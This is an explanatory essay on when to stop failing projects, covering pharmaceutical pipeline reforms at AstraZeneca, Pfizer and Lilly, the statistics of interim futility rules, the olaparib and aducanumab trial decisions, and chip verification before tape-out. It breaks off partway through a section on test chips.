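The trial costs and pass rates given earlier, which put the cost of one approval at $434 million, show when the proposal pays. Suppose a company adds a $5 million test for every drug that leaves Phase I. This is the new cost per approval:

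| Failures the test catches | It stops no other drugs | It also stops 10% of the other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the drugs that would fail in Phase II | $416 million | $438 million |
| Half of the drugs that would fail in Phase II or III | $367 million | $394 million |

The test saves little if it predicts only Phase II results, because a Phase II program costs just $21 million and the company has to test every drug. If the test also stops one good drug in ten, the saving disappears because the company has to start more drugs to replace those it lost. A test that also predicts Phase III failures is worth much more.

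### What went wrong at AstraZeneca

In 2007 AstraZeneca was trying to develop more drugs faster. Pharm Exec's *A crush of Phase III failures triggered an R&D turnaround at AstraZeneca* reported that the company had cut two and a half years from its development time and expanded its pipeline to 157 projects. It had also had four late-stage failures in two years.

AstraZeneca later reviewed 142 of its projects from 2005 to 2010, covering the stages from the choice of a candidate drug to the end of Phase II. Scientists and doctors from the project teams filled in questionnaires. *Retrospective analysis of a pharmaceutical company's R&D pipeline* (Kouros-Mehr, 2014) summarizes the results. The company had closed 94 of the projects, 33 before any human trial and 61 during trials. Safety problems caused about 27 of the 33 closures before human trials (82%). A gate works well when it stops a toxic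 drug before anyone takes it, and these failures were also fairly cheap.

AstraZeneca let unusually many drugs through Phase I, then lost a disproportionate number in Phase II, where failures were more expensive (Krol, 2014, *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection*). In 40% of the projects that closed because the drug didn't work, the teams said they had lacked clear evidence linking the target to the disease, or a well-validated animal model. Of the Phase II projects whose target had a known genetic link to the disease in people, only 27% failed.

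These answers are weaker evidence than they look. Some projects were still running, so the 27% probably rose later. The teams also filled in the questionnaires after many projects had failed, and people who know a drug failed may remember having more doubts than they had at the time.

AstraZeneca had made the problem worse by judging teams on the number of drugs in testing, which rewarded them for advancing any drug that met the minimum standard. The reviewers wrote that this may have replaced "truth-seeking" behavior with "progression-driven" behavior.

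The targets also encouraged teams to add back-up molecules to replace the main drug if it failed, but these were often only minor variations on it. One project had seven back-ups, and all of them failed because of the same toxic effect in preclinical tests. If seven unrelated molecules each had an even chance of being toxic, the chance of all seven being toxic would be 1 in 128. Near-copies tend to fail together, so the seven back-ups made the pipeline look fuller without making the project much more likely to succeed.

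### The 5R framework

In 2011 AstraZeneca began to judge its projects by five criteria, which it called the 5R framework:

| Criterion | What a team should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Right target | A strong link between the target and the disease, and a biomarker that helps to predict whether the drug works |
| Right tissue | Enough of the drug reaches the part of the body where it has to act |
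| Right safety | A clear margin between helpful and harmful doses, and an understanding of possible side effects |
| Right patients | Which patients are likely to benefit, and whether the benefit to them justifies the risk |
| Right commercial potential | An advantage over the treatments that will exist at launch, and a reason for insurers to pay |

A review of decisions on 44 Phase II programs at Pfizer shows why the tissue criterion matters. *Can the flow of medicines be improved?* (Morgan, Van Der Graaf and colleagues, 2012) found that most of the failures came from a lack of efficacy, but in 43% of cases the researchers couldn't tell whether the trial had properly tested the drug's mechanism. If too little of a drug reaches its target, for example, the trial costs as much as any other but doesn't show whether the company should give up on the target or make a better molecule.

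AstraZeneca added a sixth criterion, the right culture, because the other five would achieve little if teams still earned credit for volume. Teams now had to explain how they expected their drug to affect the disease. Managers encouraged them to look for biomarkers and for groups of patients who might respond best, and made decisions more quantitatively. By 2014 the early portfolio was much smaller. Fewer drugs were passing Phase I and more were passing Phase II, as one would expect if the company was stopping weak drugs sooner.

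In 2018 AstraZeneca reported that its success rate from candidate selection to the end of Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. At those rates, one success takes about five candidates instead of 25. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* gives an industry average of 6%.

### Pfizer and Lilly's Chorus unit

Pfizer reported an even larger change. According to *Achieving end-to-end success in the clinic* (2022), the share of its drugs that went from first human trial to approval rose from 2% in 2010 to 21% in 2020. The paper attributes part of the increase to a practice called Signs of Clinical Activity, which Schuhmacher and colleagues describe as testing many compounds in Phase I and moving only the most promising into late trials.

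Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate* gives the rates for each phase:

| Period ending | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | First human trial to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48% | 15% | 70% | 5% |
| 2020 | 48% | 52% | 85% | 21% |

Most of Pfizer's improvement came from Phase II. If the Phase II pass rate alone had changed, the overall rate would have risen from 5% to about 17%. A company that stops weak drugs in Phase I should see its pass rate there fall, as AstraZeneca's did, but Pfizer's stayed at 48%, possibly because better drugs entered its trials or because it moved to easier diseases.

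Pfizer's later account, *Breaking Industry Standards with Lightspeed*, gives an overall rate of 18% at the end of 2022, a little lower but still far above the 2010 rate. It also gives a Phase II rate of 60% at the end of 2021.

Lilly set up Chorus, a small, operationally independent unit that takes a drug from candidate selection to proof of concept, the first good evidence that the drug works in patients (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015, *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D*). Companies usually plan a drug's development as if it will succeed. McKinsey's *The road to positive R&D returns* gives the example of two-year cancer-risk studies, which often begin before proof of concept, so the money is wasted if the drug then fails. McKinsey names Chorus as one attempt to cut such costs.

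Lilly said that Chorus reached decisions about 12 months earlier than the usual approach, at about half the cost. According to Pharmafile, the unit had by then delivered data on 17 molecules, six of which had a positive proof of concept. That 35% rate is close to ordinary Phase II pass rates, so Lilly's claim was mainly that Chorus made failures cheaper. Phases I and II account for about $255 million of the $434 million spent on trials for each approval. Halving the cost of both phases would cut trial spending per approval by about 29%, but Chorus would save less because proof of concept often comes before the end of Phase II.

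The saving would also shrink if the cheaper trials missed more of the drugs that work, as small Phase II trials did in Burt and colleagues' simulation. Chorus would therefore have to save money by postponing unnecessary work and cutting delays, while keeping its trials large enough to detect a benefit.

### Checking the companies' claims

The companies calculated these rates themselves by comparing their results before and after a reform. They also had reasons to report progress. Krol notes that AstraZeneca published its 2014 review while resisting a $117 billion takeover bid from Pfizer.

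AstraZeneca also changed several other things at the same time, including how it chose targets, selected patients and tested for safety. *Six decades of evidence* therefore argues that the rise from 4% to 19% can't isolate the effect of animal testing, and it can't isolate the effect of any other single change either, including stricter gates.

The choice of years may also have raised the success rate. Few drugs can go from candidate selection to the end of Phase III within five years, so the 19% must mostly combine the results of different drugs at different stages. Many of the drugs that finished Phase III in 2012–2016 were already candidates before the reform began.

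Projects that AstraZeneca closed in 2011, the first year of the reform, count in neither period. Suppose a company has 100 projects, of which four will succeed, and closes 50 of the other 96 before it starts counting again. Its success rate doubles from 4% to 8%, but it produces no more drugs. Closing those projects still saves money, but the success rate overstates the gain.

Changing the mix of diseases has a similar effect. Pfizer went from 104 molecules in ten disease areas at the end of 2010 to 54 molecules in five areas in 2020, according to Scrip's *A Slimmed-Down Pfizer Sets A New R&D Goal*. It also left neuroscience, where drugs fail unusually often. If half of a company's 100 drugs have a 5% chance of approval and the other half have 15%, the average is 10%. Dropping the harder half raises the rate to 15% but reduces the expected number of approvals from 10 to 7.5. BioCentury's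 *R is for readout* (2018) makes a related criticism of AstraZeneca, whose data covered well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, while the journal considered new biology a more telling test.

Companies also tend to reform after a bad period, when some recovery would probably follow anyway. This explains more of the improvement at Pfizer than at AstraZeneca. Pfizer's 2% success rate was far below the industry's roughly 11%, so returning to the average would account for nearly half of its gain. AstraZeneca's 4% was already close to the industry's rate over the same stages, so returning to the average would have raised it only to about 6%.

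Luck also matters when the numbers are small. If a company completes 20 Phase II projects, each with a 29% chance of passing (the industry average that Pfizer used), there is about a 4% chance that at least half will pass. Among 18 such companies, there is about an even chance that at least one does this well, and that company has the most reason to publish its results. Pfizer's 60% a year later makes luck a less likely explanation, although the two periods probably share many drugs.

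General progress in drug development is a poor explanation for the improvement at AstraZeneca and Pfizer, because the industry-wide likelihood of approval fell over roughly the same period. The improvement is probably real, but the companies' figures don't show how much of it came from stopping drugs earlier.

Schuhmacher and colleagues, working outside the companies, calculated less favorable figures from public records. For 2006 to 2022, they give a likelihood of approval of 13.2% for AstraZeneca, 11.5% for Pfizer and 11.1% for Lilly, all below the 14.3% average for the 18 companies. These figures don't rule out an improvement, because the period includes years before the reforms. Pfizer's 11.5%, for example, could combine a low rate early on with a high one later.

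### Eroom's law

The long decline in drug research productivity is called Eroom's law. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950.

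Stopping weak drugs earlier could reverse only a small part of the decline in productivity. At the trial costs used above, a company that never gave a failing drug to a patient would spend about $120 million per approval instead of $434 million. Because productivity has halved roughly every nine years, that saving would undo about 17 years of the decline.

Other causes have little to do with when a company stops a project. *Managing risks in drug discovery* notes that new drugs have to beat good existing treatments and that regulators have become more demanding. In 2008, for example, the FDA asked for long-term heart safety trials of new diabetes drugs.

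There are signs of a recovery, but they are hard to interpret. Deloitte (2021) found that ten of 15 large companies improved their projected return on research that year. The combined return was higher than in 2020 even without emergency COVID-19 products, and the average cost of developing a drug had fallen. However, the return depends partly on sales forecasts, so it can rise without companies getting more drugs for their money. Dennis Lendrem, who studies drug development, told The Medicine Maker that analyses claiming the industry had turned the corner were "deeply flawed". Schuhmacher and colleagues cite research spending of $6.1 billion per new drug and still consider success rates far too low to sustain the large companies' research.

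### Why companies are slow to stop

Lendrem calls the wastebasket the "ultimate customer" for most drug candidates and argues that ending failing projects quickly frees money for better ones. *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) discusses the barriers to "quick-kill" strategies, which move the decision to stop earlier.

The barriers to stopping a weak project differ between companies. The young firms that Guedj and Scharfstein studied often had no other candidate, so stopping could leave the managers with nothing to run. AstraZeneca had many other candidates, but its volume targets made each stop look like a loss for the team. Having more projects therefore makes a single stop easier to bear, but it doesn't guarantee better decisions.

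An independent unit like Chorus can weaken these incentives, because its staff can report a failure without ending the program they depend on. But the unit still needs the rest of the company to hand over drugs and accept its verdicts. *Lilly's Chorus Experiment*, an article in In Vivo, reported that Lilly's main research group was skeptical of Chorus and even anxious about it. Partly for that reason, the unit joined with a venture capital fund to get more molecules to test.

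### Olaparib, a drug that AstraZeneca nearly abandoned

A company that gets better at stopping projects can also stop more good ones. According to the blog DrugBaron, managers often can't know whether they are ending a future blockbuster or saving millions.

AstraZeneca came close to such a mistake with the cancer drug olaparib the year it began the 5R reform. Olaparib blocks an enzyme that cells use to repair damaged DNA. Tumors with a BRCA mutation already lack another way to repair it, so the drug should harm them more than other tumors.

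In a Phase II trial of 265 women whose ovarian cancer had returned, the disease took a median of 8.4 months to progress on olaparib, compared with 4.8 months on placebo. But an early look at the data suggested the women taking the drug would not live longer. In December 2011 AstraZeneca dropped its plans for a Phase III trial in ovarian cancer and wrote off $285 million.

Researchers then compared the women by BRCA status. Among those with a mutation, the disease took 11.2 months to progress on olaparib and 4.3 months on placebo, a much larger benefit than the average for the whole group. AstraZeneca resumed the late-stage program in 2013, and European and American regulators approved the drug in December 2014. Its sales later passed $2 billion a year.

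The company could correct this false stop because the trial had already produced the data it needed. If it had stopped after a smaller trial with few BRCA patients, it might never have seen the difference. The case also shows that the "right patients" criterion can help save drugs as well as stop them.

Success rates don't show such mistakes or how much each approval is worth. IQVIA separates cost per approval from value per approval, and a company can lower both by choosing familiar targets.

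Stopping drugs earlier could help only where the early evidence separated good drugs from bad ones and the people judging that evidence had no stake in continuing the project.

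## Stopping a trial midway: futility rules and the aducanumab trials

AstraZeneca gave up on olaparib after an early look at its trial data and later had to reverse the decision. Sponsors often plan such looks, called interim analyses, before a trial starts. An interim analysis lets the sponsor stop early if the drug clearly works, or stop for futility if the trial is unlikely to show a benefit. Stopping early can save the most money in Phase III. But partial data are noisier than data from a complete trial, so an early look can lead to a wrong decision in either direction.

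### Why repeated looks produce false positives

To compare a drug with a placebo, statisticians calculate a z-score, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. The standard error is the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. If the drug does nothing, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of trials. A sponsor who tests once and claims an effect whenever z falls outside that range will be wrong about a useless drug 5% of the time.

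If the sponsor looks after each fifth of the data and stops the first time z falls outside the range, a useless drug gets five chances to look effective instead of one. The chance of at least one false positive is then about 14%, and with ten looks it is 19%. The figure for five looks is lower than the 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, expected from five separate trials, because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones and so the results tend to agree.

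### Boundaries that restore the 5% level

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. The British statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls as the data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives their threshold as a constant divided by the square root of the amount of information collected so far. For five equally spaced looks, the threshold at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k).

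| Share of data | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Lan–DeMets version of O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 4.88 |
| 40% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.36 |
| 60% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.68 |
| 80% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.29 |
| 100% | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 |
| Chance of a false positive | 14% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop a trial early but harder to pass the final analysis. A trial that finishes with a z-score of 2.2 fails under his rule but would pass an ordinary test or O'Brien and Fleming's. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, Pocock's rule with five looks requires a maximum enrollment about 21% larger than a trial with a single analysis, compared with about 3% larger for O'Brien and Fleming's.

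A simpler rule, which *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* calls the Haybittle–Peto boundary, sets a very strict threshold at every look except the last. In the version that *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes, the probability of getting such a result by chance must be below 0.1% at each of the first four looks and below the usual 5% at the last. Together, the early looks can add at most 0.4 percentage points to the error rate.

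Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's rules assume equally spaced looks, but committees can't always meet exactly when 40% of the data are in. Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this by treating the 5% as a budget. Before the trial, the statisticians choose a function that sets how much of the budget the trial may have spent by any point. Under the version in the table, the limit is 0.08% when 40% of the data are in, 0.8% at 60%, 2.4% at 80% and the full 5% at the end. If the committee meets at 47%, the statisticians use the function to find the limit for 47% and calculate the matching threshold. In trials that count deaths or relapses, the share of data means the share of expected events, not of patients.

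These boundaries limit false positives, but the measured effect can still be inaccurate when a trial stops early. Suppose a drug works exactly as well as the trial's designers assumed. With 40% of the data in, the average z-score would be about 2.07, but O'Brien and Fleming's rule stops the trial only at 3.23 or more. Every trial that stops there would overstate the drug's effect by more than half. The FDA's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) also explains that trials are more likely to stop for benefit when their data happen to be extreme. A trial that stops early may also collect less information about side effects.

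### Conditional power

For a trial that is going badly, the question is whether it can still succeed. Conditional power is the chance that the final result will be statistically significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, give the formula:

CP = Φ( (z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t) )

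Here t is the share of the data collected and z is the current z-score. θ is the average z-score that complete trials would reach if the assumed effect were true. In the numerator, z√t is what the existing data contribute to the final z-score, θ(1 − t) is what the remaining data should add on average, and 1.96 is the target. The denominator measures how much the remaining data's contribution could vary by chance. Φ turns the result into a probability using the standard bell curve.

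Suppose that z is 0.8 halfway through a trial, so the existing data contribute 0.8 × √0.5, or 0.57. The designers gave the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of success if the drug works as well as they assumed. This makes θ 3.24 under their assumption. The conditional power depends on what the drug does in the second half:

| Assumption about the second half | Expected final z-score | Conditional power |
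|---|---|---|
| The drug has no effect | 0.57 | 2% |
| The current trend continues | 1.13 | 12% |
| The drug has half the effect the designers assumed | 1.38 | 20% |
| The drug has the full effect the designers assumed | 2.19 | 63% |

In many trials, the committee considers stopping if conditional power falls below 20%. In this trial, the same patients and results would lead the committee to stop if it assumed that the trend would continue, and to go on if it assumed the effect the trial was designed to detect.

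We can't tell from the halfway data which assumption is right. The 95% range for θ runs from −1.6 to 3.9, which includes both a useless drug and one that works as well as the designers assumed. A drug that worked that well would look this poor or worse at halfway in only about 7% of trials, so the designers' assumption now looks optimistic. But a useless drug would look this good or better in 21% of trials, so the data aren't typical of a useless drug either.

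Reverse conditional power avoids the assumption by starting with trials that only just succeed and calculating what share of them would have looked this bad or worse at the same point. Here that share is 20%, far above the 2.5% at which Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest stopping, so the trial would continue.

### How often each rule is wrong

The formula also shows how often each rule would make each kind of mistake with a single look at the halfway point:

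| Rule for stopping | Trial stops if z is below | Useless drugs stopped | Drugs that work as designed but stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional power under 20%, current trend | 0.97 | 83% | 9% |
| Reverse conditional power under 2.5% | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| Conditional power under 20%, design effect | −0.36 | 36% | 0.4% |

The trend rule stops more than twice as many trials of ineffective drugs as the design-effect rule, but it also stops many more trials of drugs that work. About half of those trials of working drugs would have failed at the end anyway. The number of wrongly stopped trials rises with each additional look at the data. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculated that a trial with 90% power would have only a 69% chance of success if it applied the trend rule at six looks, compared with at least 87.5% under the design-effect rule, even with continuous checks. They therefore recommend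 using the design effect for the main calculation.

The advice to assume the design effect suits a sponsor that can't risk losing a good drug, but it can delay stopping a useless one. *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* found that, with a 10% threshold, the trend assumption could detect a useless treatment after only 20–30% of the trial, while the design effect took longer. When the treatment worked as planned, however, conditional power under the trend assumption fluctuated widely. *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials* uses the design effect because it gives trials the least chance of stopping early and so yields the most information. A company with plenty of other candidates might reasonably prefer the trend assumption.

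Sponsors can also set a total allowed risk of false stops and divide it among the interim looks, as Lan and DeMets did for false positives. With four looks and 85% power, a cautious rule stops the trial at the first look only if z is below −1.06. An aggressive rule stops it if z is below 0.28, even if the results slightly favor the drug. To keep the same power, the aggressive rule needs about 34% more patients than the cautious one.

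The choice of boundary can determine whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied different rules to a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The trial's hazard ratio compared the rate of disease progression on the new treatment with the rate on the other treatment, so a number below 1 favored the new one. Two-thirds of the way through, an O'Brien–Fleming rule with a limit of 0.88 would have let the trial continue at a ratio of 0.87, while a Pocock rule with a limit of 0.85 would have stopped it at 0.88.

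The LUME-Lung 2 trial tested whether adding the drug nintedanib to chemotherapy delayed the progression of lung cancer. In March 2011, with about half of the expected events recorded, conditional power under the current trend was 10%, and the data monitoring board relied on that figure when it recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. The sponsor stopped enrollment, but more than a year later the final analysis showed a statistically significant benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that, at the time of the stop, conditional power under the design effect would have been 62% and reverse conditional power 19%, and that neither would have been close to low enough to stop the trial.

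Another problem was that the interim analysis used the trial doctors' judgments of whether the cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used a central review. When other statisticians recalculated conditional power at seven points in the trial, it fell below 20% only at the point where the board had looked. The final result was barely significant, so patients may have lost only a modest benefit because of the stop.

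Readers of a report on a stopped trial usually can't tell which assumption the committee made. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that two-thirds of trials reported as stopped for futility gave no statistical details. Eleven gave a figure for conditional power, but only two of these stated the assumption behind it.

### Who decides, and when a rule can be broken

The people running a trial shouldn't see its interim results. Doctors who knew that the drug was ahead might hesitate to enroll patients who could get the placebo, or might judge their patients' progress differently. Sponsors therefore appoint an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians who have no part in running the trial. A statistician outside the trial team prepares the results for each group, and the committee recommends whether to continue. The sponsor normally makes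 the final decision. The FDA draft asks sponsors to discuss the planned rules with the committee in advance, so that its members understand and support them.

A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. A binding rule obliges the sponsor to stop once the trial crosses the futility boundary. Some of the ineffective drugs it stops would have passed at the end by luck, so statisticians can lower the success threshold slightly and still keep the false-positive rate at 5%. If the sponsor ignores the rule and continues, that rate rises above 5%. With a non-binding rule, statisticians set the success threshold as if the futility rule didn't exist, so the sponsor can override the rule without raising the false-positive rate. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues recommend non-binding rules because committees almost always have to consider more than one number.

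Sometimes a trial with little chance of success is still worth finishing. Doctors had long given certain drugs to heart attack patients to suppress irregular heartbeats, and it took strong evidence from a large trial to convince them that the drugs were harmful. Finishing also makes more sense when the sponsor has already enrolled all the participants, since most of the remaining cost is follow-up.

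Other trials are stopped because they can't show whether a treatment works. ACTIV-4B tested drugs against blood clots in Covid-19 outpatients, and its designers expected 4–8% of the control group to die or develop serious complications. Only five of the 558 patients who started treatment, across all four groups, had done so when the investigators stopped the trial. With so few cases, a null result would have been little evidence of whether the drugs worked.

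### Adaptive designs and the E20 guideline

Futility stopping is the simplest form of adaptive design, in which researchers can change a trial based on its own data, following a plan written before it starts. Other adaptive designs let researchers enlarge the sample, choose between doses or drop one of several treatments.

RECOVERY, a British trial of Covid-19 treatments in hospital patients, compared several drugs with usual care. In June 2020 its monitoring committee advised the investigators to look at the results for hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, and they stopped giving it to new patients. In the final analysis, 27.0% of patients on the drug had died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% on usual care. The rest of the trial continued, and the same month it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. The investigators could drop a treatment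 with little waste because they still needed the hospitals to test the others, and they had to wait only 28 days for each patient's result.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and industry groups, is writing a common guideline on such designs, called E20. Its members endorsed a draft on June 25, 2025. Under the draft, sponsors of trials meant to confirm that a drug works should justify each planned change. One reason for caution is that changing the sample size in response to the measured effect can more than double the rate of false positives if statisticians analyze the data in the ordinary way. The draft generally favors methods that let a sponsor depart from its planned rule. For example, if two doses work equally well but the higher one causes unexpected harm, the sponsor should be able to choose the lower one.

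Drug companies have mostly praised the draft, but Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reported their objection that sponsors would have to do more to justify an adaptive design than an ordinary one. The European Medicines Agency has passed such comments to the working group revising the text, according to its *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs*. E20 was still a draft in October 2026. The guideline that members adopted in final form at the June 2026 assembly was an annex on good clinical practice, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, a report by the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic. The next assembly was due to meet on November 17 and 18, 2026.

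### The aducanumab trials

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In an early trial, it cleared amyloid, and patients on higher doses seemed to decline more slowly. Its developer, Biogen, then went straight to two nearly identical Phase III trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which started in 2015 and enrolled about 1,650 patients each.

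Patients received a placebo, a low dose or a high dose every four weeks for 76 weeks. Doctors then measured each patient's decline on a scale that rates six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3. The maximum total is 18, and a higher total means worse dementia.

In March 2019 Biogen ended both trials after a planned futility analysis. According to *Amyloid-β and α-Synuclein Immunotherapy*, an independent group had combined the data from the two trials and found that the drug was unlikely to meet its main goals. If both trials measure the same effect, pooling doubles the data and gives a steadier estimate. But if the trials differ, the worse one's results can pull the better one below the futility threshold.

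Suppose two trials are halfway through, with z-scores of 1.5 and −0.8. If the first trial's own trend continues, it has a 59% chance of success. If the committee instead assumes that the remaining patients in both trials will follow the average trend of the two, that chance drops to 18%, and a rule that stops trials below 20% would stop both. The committee might still be right to pool the trials, because chance alone would make two trials of the same drug differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

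Biogen reversed its position about six months after the stop. According to *Comparative Analysis of Aducanumab, Zagotenemab and Pioglitazone as Targeted Treatment Strategies*, the company claimed that its first analysis had been less accurate and that a larger data set showed EMERGE had succeeded. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that patients in EMERGE declined by 1.35 points on the high dose, compared with 1.74 on placebo. That is a difference of 0.39 points, or a 22% slower decline. The low dose in EMERGE did not meet the goal, and neither dose in ENGAGE showed a benefit. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* notes that patients on the high dose in ENGAGE did slightly worse than those on placebo.

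The investigators suggested that the dose explained the split. Aducanumab can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain, so they at first limited the dose for patients with a gene variant that raises this risk. During the trials they allowed these patients the full dose, and let patients who had paused treatment because of swelling build back up to their target dose. Because the two trials enrolled patients at different rates, the changes reached more people in EMERGE. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 29% of patients in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE reached full dosing.

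### Whether the rule or its use was at fault

If the dose explanation is right, the rule was badly designed for these trials. It pooled patients from two trials that had given different amounts of the drug, and it used earlier patients' results to forecast those of later patients, who would receive more. In the example with a z-score of 0.8, conditional power was 12% if the trend continued, but it would rise to more than a third if the drug worked twice as well in the second half because patients were getting more of it.

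One can also defend the rule and blame the way Biogen used it. Pooling made sense when the two trials had the same design, and nobody could have known in 2015 that the doses would change. But Biogen knew about the changes by the time of the analysis, and could have asked whether the forecast still made sense or judged the trials separately. Both trials had finished enrolling, so waiting for more data would have cost much less than starting again. But waiting would have kept patients on a drug that looked useless and had serious side effects. In the early trial, half of those on the highest dose developed brain swelling.

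The second explanation seems stronger, because a futility forecast is only a guide and the dosing changes gave a specific reason to distrust this one. But neither explanation shows that the drug worked. Biogen compared two doses with placebo in each of two trials, so even if the drug did nothing, the chance that at least one of the four comparisons would significantly favor it was a little under 10%. *Clinical trials of new drugs for Alzheimer disease* reports that some high-dose patients in ENGAGE declined at about the same slow rate as those in EMERGE. But researchers looked for this group after the main result had failed, and patients who can tolerate a high dose for longer may differ in other ways that affect how fast they decline.

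Stopping the trials also made it harder to tell whether aducanumab worked, because Biogen, unlike AstraZeneca with olaparib, had cut off data that might have settled the question. Only 874 of the 1,643 patients in EMERGE and 938 of the 1,653 in ENGAGE completed the study, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, so the final analysis had to estimate the outcome for many of the others. *FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease* adds that Biogen ended a smaller trial, on managing the side effects, because of the same futility analysis.

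### The approval and the withdrawal

In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers whether it could treat EMERGE as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten of the 11 voted no, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through accelerated approval. This allows a drug for a serious disease onto the market if it changes a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The marker was amyloid, which the drug had reduced in both trials, even though patients in ENGAGE had not benefited.

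The FDA required Biogen to run another trial, ENVISION, to confirm the benefit. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end ENVISION, for reasons it said were unrelated to the drug's safety or effectiveness. ENVISION might have shown whether stopping the earlier trials in 2019 was a mistake, but it ended before it could answer that question.

Interim results could guide the decision to stop a trial only if the patients not yet measured would respond like those already measured.

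## Chip tape-out and Nvidia's Blackwell mask change

A drug company can look at its data while a trial is still running, but a chip maker can't turn on a chip until it is finished. After tape-out, when the company sends the finished design to a factory, it waits months for the first chips. Changing the circuits after tape-out requires new masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer. Chip makers therefore test their designs heavily before tape-out. Most first versions still need fixes, but companies usually make them and then sell the product.

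### From design code to tape-out

Engineers first describe the chip in code, which states what each part should do at every tick of the chip's clock. They then verify the code, checking that it does what the specification asks. They have three main methods:

- Simulation runs the code in software and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Engineers can see every signal, but it is slow. If the real chip ticks a billion times a second and the simulator manages 1,000, one second of the chip's life takes about 12 days.
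- Emulation loads the design onto special hardware that imitates the chip. At a million ticks a second, the same second takes about 17 minutes, so engineers can start up real software on a chip that doesn't exist yet.
- Formal proof shows mathematically that a statement holds for every possible input. Two 64-bit numbers can occur in about 3 × 10^38 combinations, far too many to simulate, but a proof that an adder works covers them all. It suits small parts best, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a circuit can be in.

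All three methods find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that teams may run 100,000 simulated tests without asking what happens at the boundary conditions. He says his company, which sells this service, finds such faults in the first two or three weeks of a project.

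Software then turns the code into a physical layout, with transistors at the bottom and many layers of metal wiring above them. Signals in this layout take time to travel and can disturb each other, which creates new problems that sign-off checks look for before tape-out. Static timing analysis adds up the delays along each path and checks that the signal arrives before the next clock tick. At two billion ticks a second, a signal has 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A 480-picosecond path passes, but it fails if interference from a neighboring wire adds 30 picoseconds, so signal integrity analysis looks for that interference.

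Sign-off is the last gate before the company pays for masks and manufacturing. A tape-out usually costs tens of millions of dollars, and the finished chip takes about six months to arrive, according to a 2025 Reuters report cited by TechNode. A company can pay more for faster manufacturing, but the chip may still not work. The newest manufacturing processes cost the most because they need more masks with finer patterns.

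### Masks, first silicon and respins

The factory shines light through the masks to print the chip's layers, one after another, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each wafer holds many copies of the chip. When the first chips, called first silicon, come back, engineers power them up, run software on them and test them at different speeds, voltages and temperatures. The chips run at full speed, so they can reveal in seconds a fault that would have taken weeks to reach in simulation.

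What a fault costs depends on how deep in the chip the correction has to go:

| Fault | Usual correction | New masks |
|---|---|---|
| A rarely used function gives wrong answers | Write software that avoids it | None |
| Two circuits are wired together wrongly | Rewire the existing transistors | Some metal layers |
| A memory is too small, or a circuit is missing | Lay out new transistors and the wiring above them | Most or all layers |

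Designers prepare for faults that they can fix by changing only the wiring. They scatter spare transistors across the chip, and these do nothing until a later version connects them. The factory can also set some wafers aside after making the transistors. If the fault turns out to be in the wiring, the factory can finish these wafers with new metal layers instead of starting again from bare silicon.

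Suppose a full set of masks costs $20 million and a new chip takes six months to make. A correction that replaces a quarter of the masks and starts from half-finished wafers might cost $5 million and take three months. Engineers often label the first version A0, a version with new metal layers A1, and a version with new transistors as well B0.

### Test chips and shared wafers

A company can also manufacture the riskiest part of a design early, as a small test chip. This helps most with circuits that depend on the physics of a new manufacturing process, such as memory cells or high-speed connections, which simulations may model poorly.

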